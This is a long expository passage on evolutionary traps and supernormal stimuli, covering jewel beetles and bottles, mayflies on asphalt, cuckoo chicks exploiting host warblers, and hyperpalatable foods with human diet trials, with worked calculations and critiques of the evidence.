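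The males kept making mistakes. In 2015, rangers putting up road signs in Kalbarri National Park, also in Western Australia, saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange objects, including safety vests, traffic cones and vehicle indicators. Anthony Desmond, a district manager for the parks department, suspected that these objects reflect light much as a female's wing cases do. If he is right, the beetle's proxy is broader than brown glass with bumps, and making bottles smooth would remove only one of the objects that satisfy it.

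### What it takes to show a trap

Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, called such cases evolutionary traps. The term generalizes the older idea of an ecological trap, in which an animal settles in poor habitat because it follows cues that used to indicate good habitat. An evolutionary trap is the same failure in any decision, such as what to eat or when to breed.

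The beetle is now a standard example. *Ecological Novelty and the Emergence of Evolutionary Traps*, a review by Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013), includes a photograph of it. The caption, as reproduced in ideonexus' *Bird Feeders, Pornography, and Other Evolutionary Traps*, describes the bottle as having "supernormal strengths" of the female's colour and reflection. The 1983 note had only suggested that colour and reflection caused the attraction.

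Robertson and Hutto (2006) had already set a stricter standard for ecological traps in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*. Animals must prefer one habitat to another, or like both equally. A reasonable measure of fitness must differ between the two habitats. Fitness must also be lower in the preferred habitat, or in one of the two if animals like them equally.

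Preference here means the likelihood that an animal chooses an option when others are equally available. Let a(X) be the preference for habitat X and w(X) the average fitness of animals that settle there. Suppose Y is the better habitat, so that w(X) < w(Y). Robertson and Hutto call X an equal-preference trap if a(X) = a(Y), and a severe trap if a(X) > a(Y), because X then draws animals away from Y.

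A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose each adult that settles in X leaves 0.5 surviving offspring, each adult in Y leaves 2, and the population needs an average of 1 to hold steady. If adults split evenly, the average is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25, and the population grows. If the habitats stay the same but nine in ten adults prefer X, the average falls to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65, and the population shrinks by about a third each generation.

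A trap can arise in three ways. People may make a poor habitat more attractive without improving it, for example by planting the shrubs that a bird looks for. They may make an attractive habitat worse without changing its cues, as when foresters spray insects in a wood that still looks green to an insect-eating bird. Or they may do both, for example if the spray also makes the leaves glisten. The first and third can raise a cue to a supernormal level and produce a severe trap, whereas the second usually produces an equal-preference trap.

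Robertson and Hutto applied their three criteria to 45 papers that either reported an ecological trap or had been cited by others as evidence of one. Only eight papers contained a reasonable measure of preference. Eighteen relied on density, but a crowded habitat may hold animals that stronger rivals have driven out of a better one. Goldeneye ducks preferred nest sites near the forest edge and the shore, but they suffered no detectable harm from this preference. Five papers met all three criteria, and two of these had no replication.

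In one of the five, a field experiment, researchers created irregular clearings in a forest. Older male indigo buntings, small songbirds that nest in scrubby growth, favoured clearings with more edge and were more likely to return to them each year, but birds breeding there raised fewer young. The chestnut-collared longspur, a grassland bird, settled as early in fields of a non-native plant as in native grassland but bred less successfully in the non-native fields, making it the only equal-preference trap among the five.

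The beetle note would fail the first criterion because the males had no choice between a bottle and a female. It would also fail the second, because one male's death is not a comparison of fitness. Gwynne and Rentz can't be faulted for this, since they set out only to report an oddity they had come across while working on something else.

### Mayflies on asphalt

Mayflies provide much better evidence. They spend most of their lives in water as larvae, and the winged adults live for only a day or two, in which they mate and lay eggs. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, studied six species at a mountain creek near Budapest, where an asphalt road runs 1 to 5 metres from the water. Every year the insects swarmed and mated above the road and laid eggs on it. A female of one of these species can carry 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and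 all eggs laid on asphalt die.

Earlier writers had explained the swarms by supposing that mayflies use roads as landmarks, and the egg-laying by the shine of wet tarmac. But females do not lay eggs on landmarks, and they laid on roads that were completely dry. Kriska and colleagues suspected polarization. Light is polarized when its waves vibrate mainly in one direction, and light reflected off flat water vibrates mainly horizontally, which many water insects use to find water. The strength of the effect is the degree of polarization,

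d = (I_max − I_min) / (I_max + I_min),

where I_max and I_min are the intensities of the light in the directions in which it vibrates most and least. It is 0 for unpolarized light and 1, or 100 per cent, for fully polarized light.

Over two seasons, around sunset, the researchers laid 1-by-2-metre sheets of different materials half a metre apart on the road. They changed the order at random and counted the mayflies landing on a 10-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds. They used black, white and grey materials to keep colour out of the comparison. The table gives their total counts for three evenings. A dash means they did not use the material that evening.

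| Surface | Degree of polarization | *Rhithrogena*, May 1996 (14 counts) | *Rhithrogena*, June 1996 (10 counts) | *Epeorus*, May 1997 (5 counts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | 530 | 217 | 241 |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 15% | – | 38 | – |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | – | – | 1 |
| Shiny white plastic | 8% | 10 | – | – |
| Matt white cloth | 3% | – | 3 | 0 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 3% | 4 | – | – |

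The most informative control was the matt black cloth, which was about as dark as the black plastic but polarized light weakly. The cloth drew one landing and the plastic drew 241, so darkness was not the attraction. Brightness was not the attraction either, or the foil would have drawn the most landings. The sheets did not differ in temperature. The swarm followed the black plastic when the researchers held it flat and moved it slowly, but ignored it when they held it upright, so that the light it reflected no longer vibrated horizontally.

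The attraction was also limited to one response, as in Tinbergen's butterflies. After swarming, mayflies roosted on black plastic, cloth and foil alike and did not try to lay eggs.

The measurements of the road fit the same explanation. Dry asphalt polarized light by about 31 per cent and wet asphalt by about 51 per cent. The insects gathered over the smoothest and darkest patches, which polarized light most strongly, and did not mate or lay over the pale, rough ones. The creek polarized light less evenly. Light reflected from the surface of water vibrates horizontally, but some light enters the water and comes back out vibrating mainly vertically, which cancels part of the polarization. In an invented example, if the surface alone returns 9 units of horizontal and 1 of vertical light, d is 80 per cent. If 2 horizontal and 4 vertical units also come up from the stream bed, the totals are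 11 and 5, and d drops to about 38 per cent. Asphalt absorbs the light that enters it, so that light does not come back out and dilute the reflection.

Kriska and colleagues conclude that asphalt can be a supernormal stimulus compared with the creek. Robertson and Hutto accept this, class the road as a severe trap, and count the study among the strongest in their review. That is slightly generous, because the test sheets all lay on the road. The mayflies chose between plastic, cloth and foil, never between asphalt and water under equal conditions. The road also had the open sky that swarming mayflies need, while trees covered much of the creek, and warmer air over the asphalt kept the insects active for about 15 minutes longer. Nobody counted what share of the eggs ended up on the road. The experiments show very clearly which cue the females follow, and all the eggs they lay on asphalt are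 lost. It is less certain whether they prefer asphalt to good water or merely fail to tell the two apart.

A related experiment on dragonflies closes some of that gap. When given a choice between crude oil and water, the dragonflies preferred the oil. Crude oil also polarizes light strongly, and dragonflies get stuck in it and die.

Later work found that lights and bridges can make the mayflies' problem worse. Females fly upstream before laying, and *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light* (Egri, Pereszlényi et al., 2017) describes how a bridge can divert them from the creek onto the road that crosses it. *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context* (Robertson, Campbell et al., 2017) adds that asphalt polarizes the lamplight it reflects at night, which makes a road look like a pond. *Confused mayflies wreak havoc on a Pennsylvania bridge*, in Science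 News, describes the bridge's lamps luring mayflies up from the river to lay and die on the roadway.

### How common traps are

There is no good estimate of how many species or populations are in evolutionary traps. Robertson and Hutto concluded in 2006 that traps were rare, hard to detect, or both. In *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, Robertson and Chalfoun (2016) called them "increasingly common". More published cases would not be enough to show that traps are becoming more common, because researchers look for traps where they already suspect them, and an insect dying in oil is easier to notice than a bird that breeds slightly less successfully in one of two fields it likes equally.

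Recent studies still tend to document either an animal's misguided choice or the harm that follows, but not both. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk*, a 2026 study, examines lake sturgeon, which time their spawning by water temperature and the moon, cues that a changing climate makes unreliable. The researchers exposed larvae to predators under different conditions and linked the shift in timing to lower survival. This is good evidence of harm, though it comes from simulated conditions rather than a count of young fish in a river. In *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss*, from 2025, young reef fish settled on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species were there. The researchers documented this choice but raised harm to the population only as a possibility.

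### Ways out

A population can escape a trap if individuals learn to avoid it or if selection changes the response. *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) considers both routes for native animals faced with an invading species.

To learn from a mistake, an animal must survive it and connect it with the cue. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* explains that animals often respond to a first encounter with whatever worked before, so the first mistake is hard to avoid. A gull chick that pecks a cardboard bill loses a little time and can try another, but a dragonfly stuck in oil can't try again. A female mayfly dies before her eggs would have hatched, so she can't learn from their loss. The beetle on the bottle stayed where he was even though the ants were a sign that something was wrong.

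Selection does not need the animal to notice anything. It needs some individuals to inherit a tendency to avoid the trap, and it works faster the more damage the trap does. In a simple model where offspring copy their parent's type, suppose that a fraction e of ordinary individuals lose all their offspring to the trap while a resistant type loses none. The odds of finding the resistant type then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − e) each generation. Going from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent multiplies the odds by 9,801, which takes

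t = ln(9,801) / ln(1/(1 − e)) generations.

If the trap ruins one individual in three, t is about 23, but if it ruins one in a thousand, t is about 9,200. A rare trap may therefore last almost indefinitely. Robertson and Hutto make the same point about trap habitats that are small compared with the good ones. This could well be the beetle's situation, since there are few bottles in a large area of bush.

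Even in the fast case, the population may die out before it adapts, and Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a trap can cause extinction if numbers fall below a critical size first. In the model above, the ordinary type loses a third of its reproduction every generation while the resistant type is still rare. The model also assumes that resistance has no drawbacks. A mayfly less drawn to polarized light would avoid roads but might also miss ponds, so it would leave more offspring than other mayflies only where a large share of eggs were laid on roads.

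In the model of *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012), traps are more likely to cause extinction when they come from damage to existing habitat than when new trap habitat is added to the landscape, presumably because the damage also removes good habitat. Many populations in the model can still survive by evolving rapidly. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modelled populations linked by animals moving between them and found that traps were most harmful when they made up much of the habitat, were very attractive and greatly reduced fitness.

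People can also help by changing the object instead of the animal. According to WGBH's story (which is unreliable on the brewery), hummingbirds in the American Midwest mistook the red insulators on electric fences for flowers, and died if their beaks touched the wire. The manufacturer stopped using red when it realized this. The Hungarian results suggest a similar remedy for roads near water. Mayflies did not mate or lay eggs over the pale, rough patches of asphalt, so a lighter and coarser surface should attract fewer of them. Their response to polarized light would stay the same, so black plastic sheets in fields would still attract them.

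## Cuckoo chicks and other signals that evolved to exploit a response

A cuckoo chick, unlike a beer bottle that attracts male jewel beetles, benefits from the response it triggers. The better it gets its foster parents to feed it, the more likely it is to survive and breed, so selection shapes the misleading stimulus as well as the response.

Nicholas Davies's *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (1999) reviews how common cuckoos exploit their hosts. In under ten seconds, a female cuckoo removes one egg from the nest of a small bird such as a reed warbler and lays her own. Her chick hatches first and, while still naked and blind, pushes the warblers' eggs out of the nest. The warblers feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, even as it grows to six times their weight.

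### One chick that sounds like four

Reed warblers feed a lone cuckoo chick about as much as a typical brood of about four of their own. In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) began by testing whether the cuckoo's size explains this. They replaced warbler broods with single blackbird or song thrush chicks that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick. The warblers fed these chicks much less than they feed a cuckoo, and about as often as a single chick of their own.

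The cuckoo's begging call mattered more. A single warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a blackbird or thrush chick about once, a whole warbler brood about 3.6 times and a lone cuckoo about 5.6 times. When the researchers put a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick and played the calls of either a cuckoo or a warbler brood, the warblers fed the chick as much as they fed a cuckoo. At ordinary warbler nests, cuckoo or brood calls also increased feeding, but a recording of one chick made no difference, so the loudspeaker alone was not the cause.

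The same three biologists published a larger study in *Nature* in 1999. In *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999* (Sridhar, 2017), an interview about that paper, Rebecca Kilner says the team wanted to know whether cuckoo chicks had a special trick or used the rules by which nestlings and parents already communicate. "It turns out they just tap into the existing rules," she says. The team measured begging, changed the number of chicks in warbler nests and counted feeding visits. They derived one equation linking a chick's need to its begging, and another linking begging to how parents respond. Because the units differed, they could not combine the equations to test whether parents bring exactly the food that chicks demand.

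Davies explains that warblers decide how much to feed by both sight and sound. A lone cuckoo shows them only one open mouth, but its fast calling makes up for the missing ones. If a pair's feeding effort were 2 points for each open mouth plus 3 points for each call per second, a brood of four warbler chicks making 3.6 calls per second would score 4 × 2 + 3.6 × 3 = 18.8, and one cuckoo making 5.6 calls per second would score 2 + 5.6 × 3 = 18.8. The call rates are measured, but the weights are invented to make the totals match.

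### Exaggeration or imitation

The cuckoo chick calls at more than one and a half times the rate of a warbler brood, but the warblers feed it only as much as they would feed a brood. Although it is a very strong stimulus compared with one warbler chick, it is better described as a good imitation of a whole brood, with its exaggerated call rate making up for a weak cue.

Warblers can work harder than this, and do so for a while when experimenters enlarge their broods. Davies suggests that a cuckoo might not benefit from overstimulating its hosts if it then relied on a feeding rate they had not evolved to sustain.

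Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, tested the long-held idea that the cuckoo's bright red mouth is a supernormal stimulus. They reddened the mouths of nestling robins, dunnocks and reed warblers, and parents of all three species gave these chicks no more food than the others. This is good evidence against the idea, though birds also see ultraviolet, so a red that matches a cuckoo's mouth to human eyes may not match it to theirs.

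The Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species, also grows up alone in its host's nest, but it makes up for the missing mouths with a visual signal. *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* (Tanaka and Ueda, 2005) describes a bare patch on the chick's wing, the same colour as the inside of its mouth, which the chick displays when a parent brings food. Live Science's *Murder and Deceit* reports that the chicks got less food when the researchers painted the patches black. The patches do not look much like mouths, but the nest is fairly dark. According to *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (2005), parents tried to put food on the patch.

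It is less clear whether the parents think they have more chicks. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2016) got equivocal responses when they changed the number of chicks in the nests of a hawk-cuckoo host. If these parents do not reliably bring more food to larger broods, the patch may simply work as a conspicuous target.

The hawk-cuckoo's wing patch may also be supernormal. In *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011) pointed out that the experiments that had discredited this idea for cuckoo mouths did not account for how birds see. They estimated how the hawk-cuckoo's signals look to its host. The mouth and especially the wing patch were more visible than the host chick's mouth, and their hue differed, mostly because they reflected more ultraviolet. That makes the patch an exaggerated cue, but showing that it is supernormal would require testing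 whether parents respond more strongly to it than to a real second mouth.

A signal that works on one host can fail on another. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played recordings of chicks beside barn swallow nests in north-eastern China, where cuckoos mostly parasitize Oriental reed warblers and only rarely swallows. They predicted that cuckoo calls would increase feeding, but both parents fed their chicks less often during calls from cuckoos raised by reed warblers. Males also fed less during calls from a cuckoo raised by swallows, though this was a single chick recorded on a phone. The experiment is a weak test of what makes swallows feed more, because the cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, and even the swallow recordings had no consistent effect. It is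 still evidence against the idea that the cuckoo's call would stimulate any parent bird.

### Why hosts put up with it

Hosts have evolved defences, mainly against the egg. Birds that cuckoos cannot use, because they nest in holes or feed their young on seeds, rarely reject odd eggs. Most of the cuckoo's regular hosts in Europe do reject them, and the cuckoos that specialize in those hosts lay eggs that match fairly well. (The match is not exact. Davies notes that cuckoo eggs tend to be larger and more finely speckled than the host's, like the dummies that herring gulls preferred, but a cuckoo is also a much larger bird than its hosts.)

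Rejection has costs, which Davies and his colleagues worked out for reed warblers facing a well-matched cuckoo egg. A pair that accepts every egg keeps its 4 eggs if no cuckoo comes and loses everything if one does. A pair that rejects will pick the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time, and the cuckoo then destroys the rest. Otherwise it removes the cuckoo's egg but breaks on average half an egg of its own, which leaves 2.5, so its average is 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75. They assumed that such a pair also makes mistakes when there is no cuckoo egg, which reduces its average from 4 eggs to about 3.6. If cuckoos lay in a share p of nests, rejecting pays when

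3.6(1 − p) + 1.75p > 4(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 19 per cent.

Cuckoos laid in 22 per cent of nests at the Cambridge group's fenland sites in 1985, 9 per cent in 1986 and about 6 per cent across Britain. The warblers were therefore usually better off accepting well-matched eggs, and they accepted 97 per cent of the model eggs of this kind. When the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection rose to 56 per cent.

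The threshold depends on the assumption that warblers mistakenly throw out their own eggs when there is no cuckoo egg. *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* disputes this, reporting that such mistakes have been found only once in blackbirds and never in any other host species. Without them, a rejecting pair would keep all 4 eggs in a nest with no cuckoo egg, and rejecting would be the better strategy at any value of p. But if rejecting had no drawbacks, it would be hard to explain why warblers relax their defences when cuckoos become scarce. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* reports that populations with fewer cuckoos tolerated more model eggs. At Wicken Fen, the share of nests with cuckoo eggs fell from 22 per cent in 1985 to between 2 and 6 per cent in 1995–97, and rejection of badly matched eggs fell from 75 to 25 per cent of nests. Davies thinks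 this was too fast for genetic change, so individual warblers must be adjusting to the risk.

Surprisingly, birds that can spot a foreign egg will still feed a foreign chick. Arnon Lotem proposed an explanation based on how hosts learn. A warbler learns what its own eggs look like from its first clutch, and if that clutch contains a cuckoo egg, it learns to accept both kinds. But a cuckoo chick is alone in the nest, so a warbler that learned what its chicks look like from a first brood with a cuckoo would reject its own young for the rest of its life.

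A simplified calculation shows how large that loss is. Let p again be the chance that a brood is a cuckoo, and let r be what a host gains in saved effort or time to nest again by rejecting a cuckoo chick, as a fraction of the value of a normal brood. After its first brood, a host that accepts every chick raises an average of 1 − p broods of its own per attempt. A host that learns gets an average of 1 − p + pr per attempt if its first brood was its own and nothing if it was a cuckoo, so its overall average is (1 − p)(1 − p + pr). This is higher than 1 − p only if r is greater than 1, which means that rejecting a cuckoo would have to be worth more than a whole normal brood, however common cuckoos were.

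Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects that the argument applies only if recognition is learned, and that in many host species first-time breeders already reject foreign eggs. He also describes small birds called gerygones that pick up living cuckoo chicks in their beaks and throw them out. He argues that this defence is rare because a host that reliably rejects cuckoo eggs seldom meets a cuckoo chick, so there is little selection for recognizing one. Attisano, Sato and colleagues (2021), in *Discrimination and ejection of eggs and nestlings by the fan-tailed gerygone*, studied a bird that fits this pattern. It seems to accept cuckoo eggs that look nothing like its own, yet it ejects cuckoo chicks that closely resemble its own.

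Some hosts may not have had time to evolve a defence. Brown-headed cowbirds, which also lay in other birds' nests, spread through North America over the last two centuries as people cleared the forests. Davies reports that grassland birds, which have lived alongside cowbirds for much longer, reject cowbird eggs more than forest birds do. Among the grassland birds, the species that lose most to cowbirds also reject their eggs most. The forest birds show no such pattern, as one would expect if selection had only begun to act on them.

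### Traps in courtship

Males can also exploit a response through a sensory trap, a display that resembles something females respond to for reasons unrelated to mating. Male *Neumania papillator* water mites tremble their legs, and hunting females approach them as if they were prey. This does not necessarily harm the females. A female that ignored such vibrations might miss real meals, and she and her mate both benefit from their young, whereas a warbler gains nothing from raising a cuckoo.

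Females can also separate the feeding response from sexual attraction. In some Mexican fish of the family Goodeidae, males have a yellow band on the tail that looks like the damselfly larvae females eat. Where the band is most conspicuous, females are less inclined to treat it as food but are still attracted to the male.

Female sticklebacks show that a preference can exist before any male can exploit it. In experiments published in 1989, W. J. Rowland presented females with two dummy males of different sizes at once, moving them on a carousel to imitate a courting male's circling. The larger dummy was 25 per cent longer than the largest males in the population. Females divided their following between the dummies roughly in proportion to size, and the area each dummy presented to view was the best predictor of the split. If one dummy were 25 per cent longer than another of the same shape,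 its area would be about 1.56 times as large, and it would get about 61 per cent of the following.

This is a clearer case of supernormality than the beetle on the bottle, because the females had a choice. But the preference was only partial, and Rowland compared dummies with each other rather than with a live male. He suggested that such a preference could lead males to evolve more extreme traits without any change in what females prefer. Larger males would attract more females as soon as they appeared, and selection would favour them until the disadvantages of size outweighed the extra matings.

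### How far and how fast a proxy fails

An accidental stimulus such as a bottle or a road can appear suddenly and at full strength, before animals can evolve a defence. The harm it does depends largely on how common it is and how closely it happens to match the cue. It becomes more effective over time only by chance. Its persistence does not depend on its victims, so a road will draw mayflies to lay eggs on it however few are left.

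A signal that evolves to exploit a response starts weak and improves over generations, so the exploited animals have time to evolve defenses. Selection on the signal can find weaknesses that accident would rarely find, such as the warblers' tendency to count calls instead of chicks. But selection strengthens the signal only as long as this benefits the exploiter, so the response it draws can stay well below the strongest the animal could give. Exploitation is also limited because cuckoos need hosts. In a mathematical model that Davies describes, the cuckoo population shrinks as rejection spreads among its hosts, which can lead to a stable mixture of accepting and rejecting hosts. A computer search for inputs that a trained scorer rates highly is also directed rather than accidental, but it need not face comparable limits.

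Directed exploitation is also harder to escape, because the exploiter can evolve in response. Bottles would not change if male beetles evolved to ignore brown glass, but cuckoos do. Gerygones throw out bronze-cuckoo chicks, and *Visual mimicry of host nestlings by cuckoos* (2011) reports that the chicks of three bronze-cuckoo species closely resemble their hosts' own young as the hosts see them.

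## Hyperpalatable food and the human appetite

A food company, like a cuckoo, profits from the response it provokes, and it can keep changing its products to make that response stronger. Many researchers suspect that something like this has happened to the human appetite. Sugar, fat and salt were scarce for most of human evolution. Sweetness usually meant ripe fruit or honey, fattiness meant a dense source of energy, and saltiness meant a mineral that the body loses daily and cannot make. People who liked these tastes and ate plenty of them when they could were presumably better fed and left more descendants. Shops now sell all three cheaply and in high concentrations, and the same liking leads people to eat more than is good for them.

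On this hypothesis, taste is a proxy for nutrition and can fail in the same two ways as the animals' proxies. The cue can be exaggerated, as in a doughnut, which is fattier and sweeter than any wild fruit, or detached from nutrition, as in a diet cola, which is sweet but contains almost no energy.

Feeding experiments can test whether people respond more strongly to modern foods than to natural ones, and whether sugar, fat and salt are the reason. It is much harder to find out whether this response reduces the number of descendants people have.

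### Putting numbers on "hyperpalatable"

For years "hyperpalatable" meant little more than food that people find hard to stop eating. In 2019 the psychologist Tera Fazzino and her colleagues proposed thresholds, which *The Nutrition Facts of Comfort Foods in the United States* sets out. A food qualifies if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- Fat and sugar: more than 20 per cent of its calories come from fat and more than 20 per cent from sugar.
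- Fat and sodium: more than 25 per cent of its calories come from fat, and sodium makes up at least 0.30 per cent of its weight.
- Carbohydrate and sodium: more than 40 per cent of its calories come from carbohydrate, and sodium makes up at least 0.20 per cent of its weight.

Sugar counts at 4 kilocalories (kcal) per gram whether it is added or natural, and the carbohydrate figure leaves out sugar and fibre, as *Nutritional value and environmental aspects of high-protein ultra-processed foods* explains. (That survey of German products gives 25 instead of 40 per cent for carbohydrate, which looks like a slip.)

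Take ice cream, which is also a stock example in arguments over whether evolution is any guide to how trained AI will behave. A typical 100 grams of vanilla has about 207 kcal, with 11 grams of fat, 24 grams of carbohydrate (21 of them sugar) and 80 milligrams of sodium. Fat supplies 9 kcal per gram, so:

- fat: 11 × 9 / 207 = 48 per cent of calories
- sugar: 21 × 4 / 207 = 41 per cent of calories
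- sodium: 0.08 per cent of weight

Ice cream has twice the fat and sugar needed to meet the fat-and-sugar criterion, but far too little sodium to meet the other two. In Norway, 64 per cent of desserts and ice creams meet the fat-and-sugar criterion, according to *The prevalence and co-occurrence of emulsifiers, thickeners and stabilizers in food products*, and 58 per cent of the 41,899 products in that analysis meet at least one of the three criteria.

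Plain whole-milk yoghurt also passes the fat-and-sugar test. It has about 61 kcal, 3.3 grams of fat and 4.7 grams of sugar per 100 grams, so it gets 49 per cent of its calories from fat and 31 per cent from sugar. Milk, including human breast milk, would pass too, but *The Italian food environment may confer protection from hyper-palatable foods* notes that the definition does not apply to drinks. This is a problem for using the thresholds to identify supernormal foods. A food's water content does not change the share of its calories that comes from fat or sugar, so the test detects the mixture but not how concentrated it is. Babies have always lived on this mixture, but being able to eat it at any age, at three times the energy density of breast milk, is new.

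The evidence that the thresholds pick out foods people overeat is modest. *Hyper-palatable foods in elementary school lunches* cites what it calls preliminary evidence that the definition includes fast food and excludes raw fruit, as its designers expected, and that healthy people tend to choose the foods it includes. *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, a critique from April 2026, calls the concept circular because hyperpalatable foods are defined by nutrient combinations linked to overeating, and their hyperpalatability is then used to explain the overeating. Asking people how much they like a food before looking at its nutrients avoids this problem. *Nutritional Intelligence?* (October 2026) did this with 62 healthy Finns, who rated pictures of familiar snacks, and hyperpalatable foods did not dominate their ratings.

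### Why fat and carbohydrate together

The idea that combinations matter has better support than the exact thresholds. In 2018, Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and her colleagues had volunteers bid money for snacks while in a brain scanner. The snacks got their calories mainly from fat, mainly from carbohydrate, or from both. The researchers matched the three kinds for calories, familiarity and liking.

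Volunteers bid more for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for fatty or carbohydrate-rich snacks, and brain areas involved in valuing rewards responded more strongly to the mixed snacks. The mixed snacks held no more energy than the others, so if the values of fat and carbohydrate simply added, their price should have fallen between the other two. Researchers call the surplus supra-additive. Tinbergen's summation rule does not allow for it, because each cue in his rule contributes the same amount regardless of the other cues. The volunteers also judged the energy in fatty snacks more accurately than in the other two kinds, so they paid most for foods whose energy they could not judge especially well.

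*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have since replicated the preference for foods combining fat and carbohydrate in the United States and Britain. In *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, rats with unlimited food ate a mixture of fat and carbohydrate about as eagerly as potato chips, but ate fat alone or carbohydrate alone less eagerly. However, *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight* (Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues, 2021) found the effect in people of healthy weight and not in people with overweight or obesity. If the combination's extra appeal caused obesity, we would expect it to be clearest in people with obesity, unless weight gain or years of eating such foods had weakened it.

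For an exaggerated cue to work, the response must also keep rising past the natural range, as the gulls' response to egg size does. *The battle over “food addiction”* describes taste experiments in which adding sugar made people of normal weight like fatty foods more, and in which liking had no upper limit as the fat content rose. These results fit that pattern but don't show that the response is innate, because learning can also push a preference past familiar examples. In peak shift, for example, an animal that has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one responds most to a stimulus beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one.

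### Four weeks on a hospital ward

In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) measured how much people eat over days and weeks, which bids for snacks do not show. Ten men and ten women lived on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. Ultra-processed foods are industrial formulations of food extracts and additives, such as packaged snacks and most breakfast cereals. The category comes from NOVA, which classifies foods by how manufacturers process them rather than by their nutrients. The meals in the two diets offered similar amounts of energy, fat, sugar, salt and fibre. The ward served meals and snacks with about twice the calories each person needed, and participants ate as much or as little as they liked.

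Participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet (standard error 106). They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. So modern food can lead people under close observation to eat more than the same people eat on unprocessed food. Three details are hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on sugar, fat and taste.

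People did not eat more sugar on the ultra-processed diet (93 grams a day against 97). They also did not rate its meals as significantly more pleasant. The gap was about 5 points on a 100-point scale, though a small real difference could go undetected with 20 people. On the one day a week when each participant stayed in a sealed chamber and ate from a separate menu, the gap in calorie intake disappeared (2,651 kcal against 2,627). The effect therefore depends on the dishes served or on the setting.

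Hall's group considered several explanations. The ultra-processed solid food had 85 per cent more energy per gram. The two diets matched in overall energy density only because the ultra-processed meals came with drinks containing a dissolved fibre supplement. Participants also ate the ultra-processed meals about 7 grams a minute faster.

Protein could account for part of the gap as well. People ate almost exactly the same amount of it on both diets, as the protein leverage hypothesis predicts. According to this hypothesis, people eat until they have had enough protein, so they take in more energy when fat and carbohydrate dilute it. Protein supplied 15.6 per cent of the calories offered in the unprocessed diet and 14 per cent in the ultra-processed one. Someone who needs 340 kcal of protein a day would reach it after about 2,180 kcal of unprocessed food or about 2,430 kcal of ultra-processed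 food, a difference of 250 kcal. Hall's group likewise calculated that protein leverage could explain at most about half of the gap. *Protein appetite as an integrator in the obesity system* finds the same pattern in American dietary surveys, where people who ate more ultra-processed food took in more energy but about as much protein as everyone else.

If the protein leverage hypothesis is right, the proxy that fails is fullness from protein, and the liking for sweet and fatty tastes may contribute little to the failure.

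### Eight weeks at home

Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, made the comparison outside the ward. In their trial, UPDATE, 55 hospital staff in London with overweight or obesity, 50 of them women, had all their meals, snacks and drinks delivered to their homes. They ate minimally processed food for eight weeks and ultra-processed food for eight weeks, in random order with a four-week break between. Both diets followed the British government's healthy-eating guide, so the ultra-processed one consisted of products with a decent nutritional profile, such as cereals and ready meals.

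People lost weight on both diets, 2.06 per cent on the minimally processed one and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. The difference grew to 1.86 percentage points when the researchers compared only each person's first diet, probably because people stuck to the second one less well. Before the trial, participants got 67 per cent of their calories from ultra-processed food. They lost weight by eating a better version of that diet, so processing alone does not necessarily cause weight gain.

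Unlike the participants on Hall's ward, these people rated the minimally processed diet lower for flavour and taste. Ten of them dropped out partway through a diet, all during the minimally processed one. Dropping out is more convincing evidence of preference than a rating, but it isn't clear evidence about taste, because participants also rated this diet lower for delivery and preparation. Control over cravings improved by about 12 points more on the minimally processed diet, as one would expect if richly flavoured food sustains the craving for it.

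### Taste, density and speed

Neither trial was designed to separate the properties that usually come together in ultra-processed food. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* argued in 2020 that Hall's results did not confirm unusual tastiness as the cause and that energy density and eating rate were better candidates. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) tested eating rate by giving 41 Dutch adults two diets for 14 days each. Both diets were about 95 per cent ultra-processed and were matched for liking, portion size and energy density, but one consisted of foods whose texture makes people eat slowly and the other of foods that people eat quickly.

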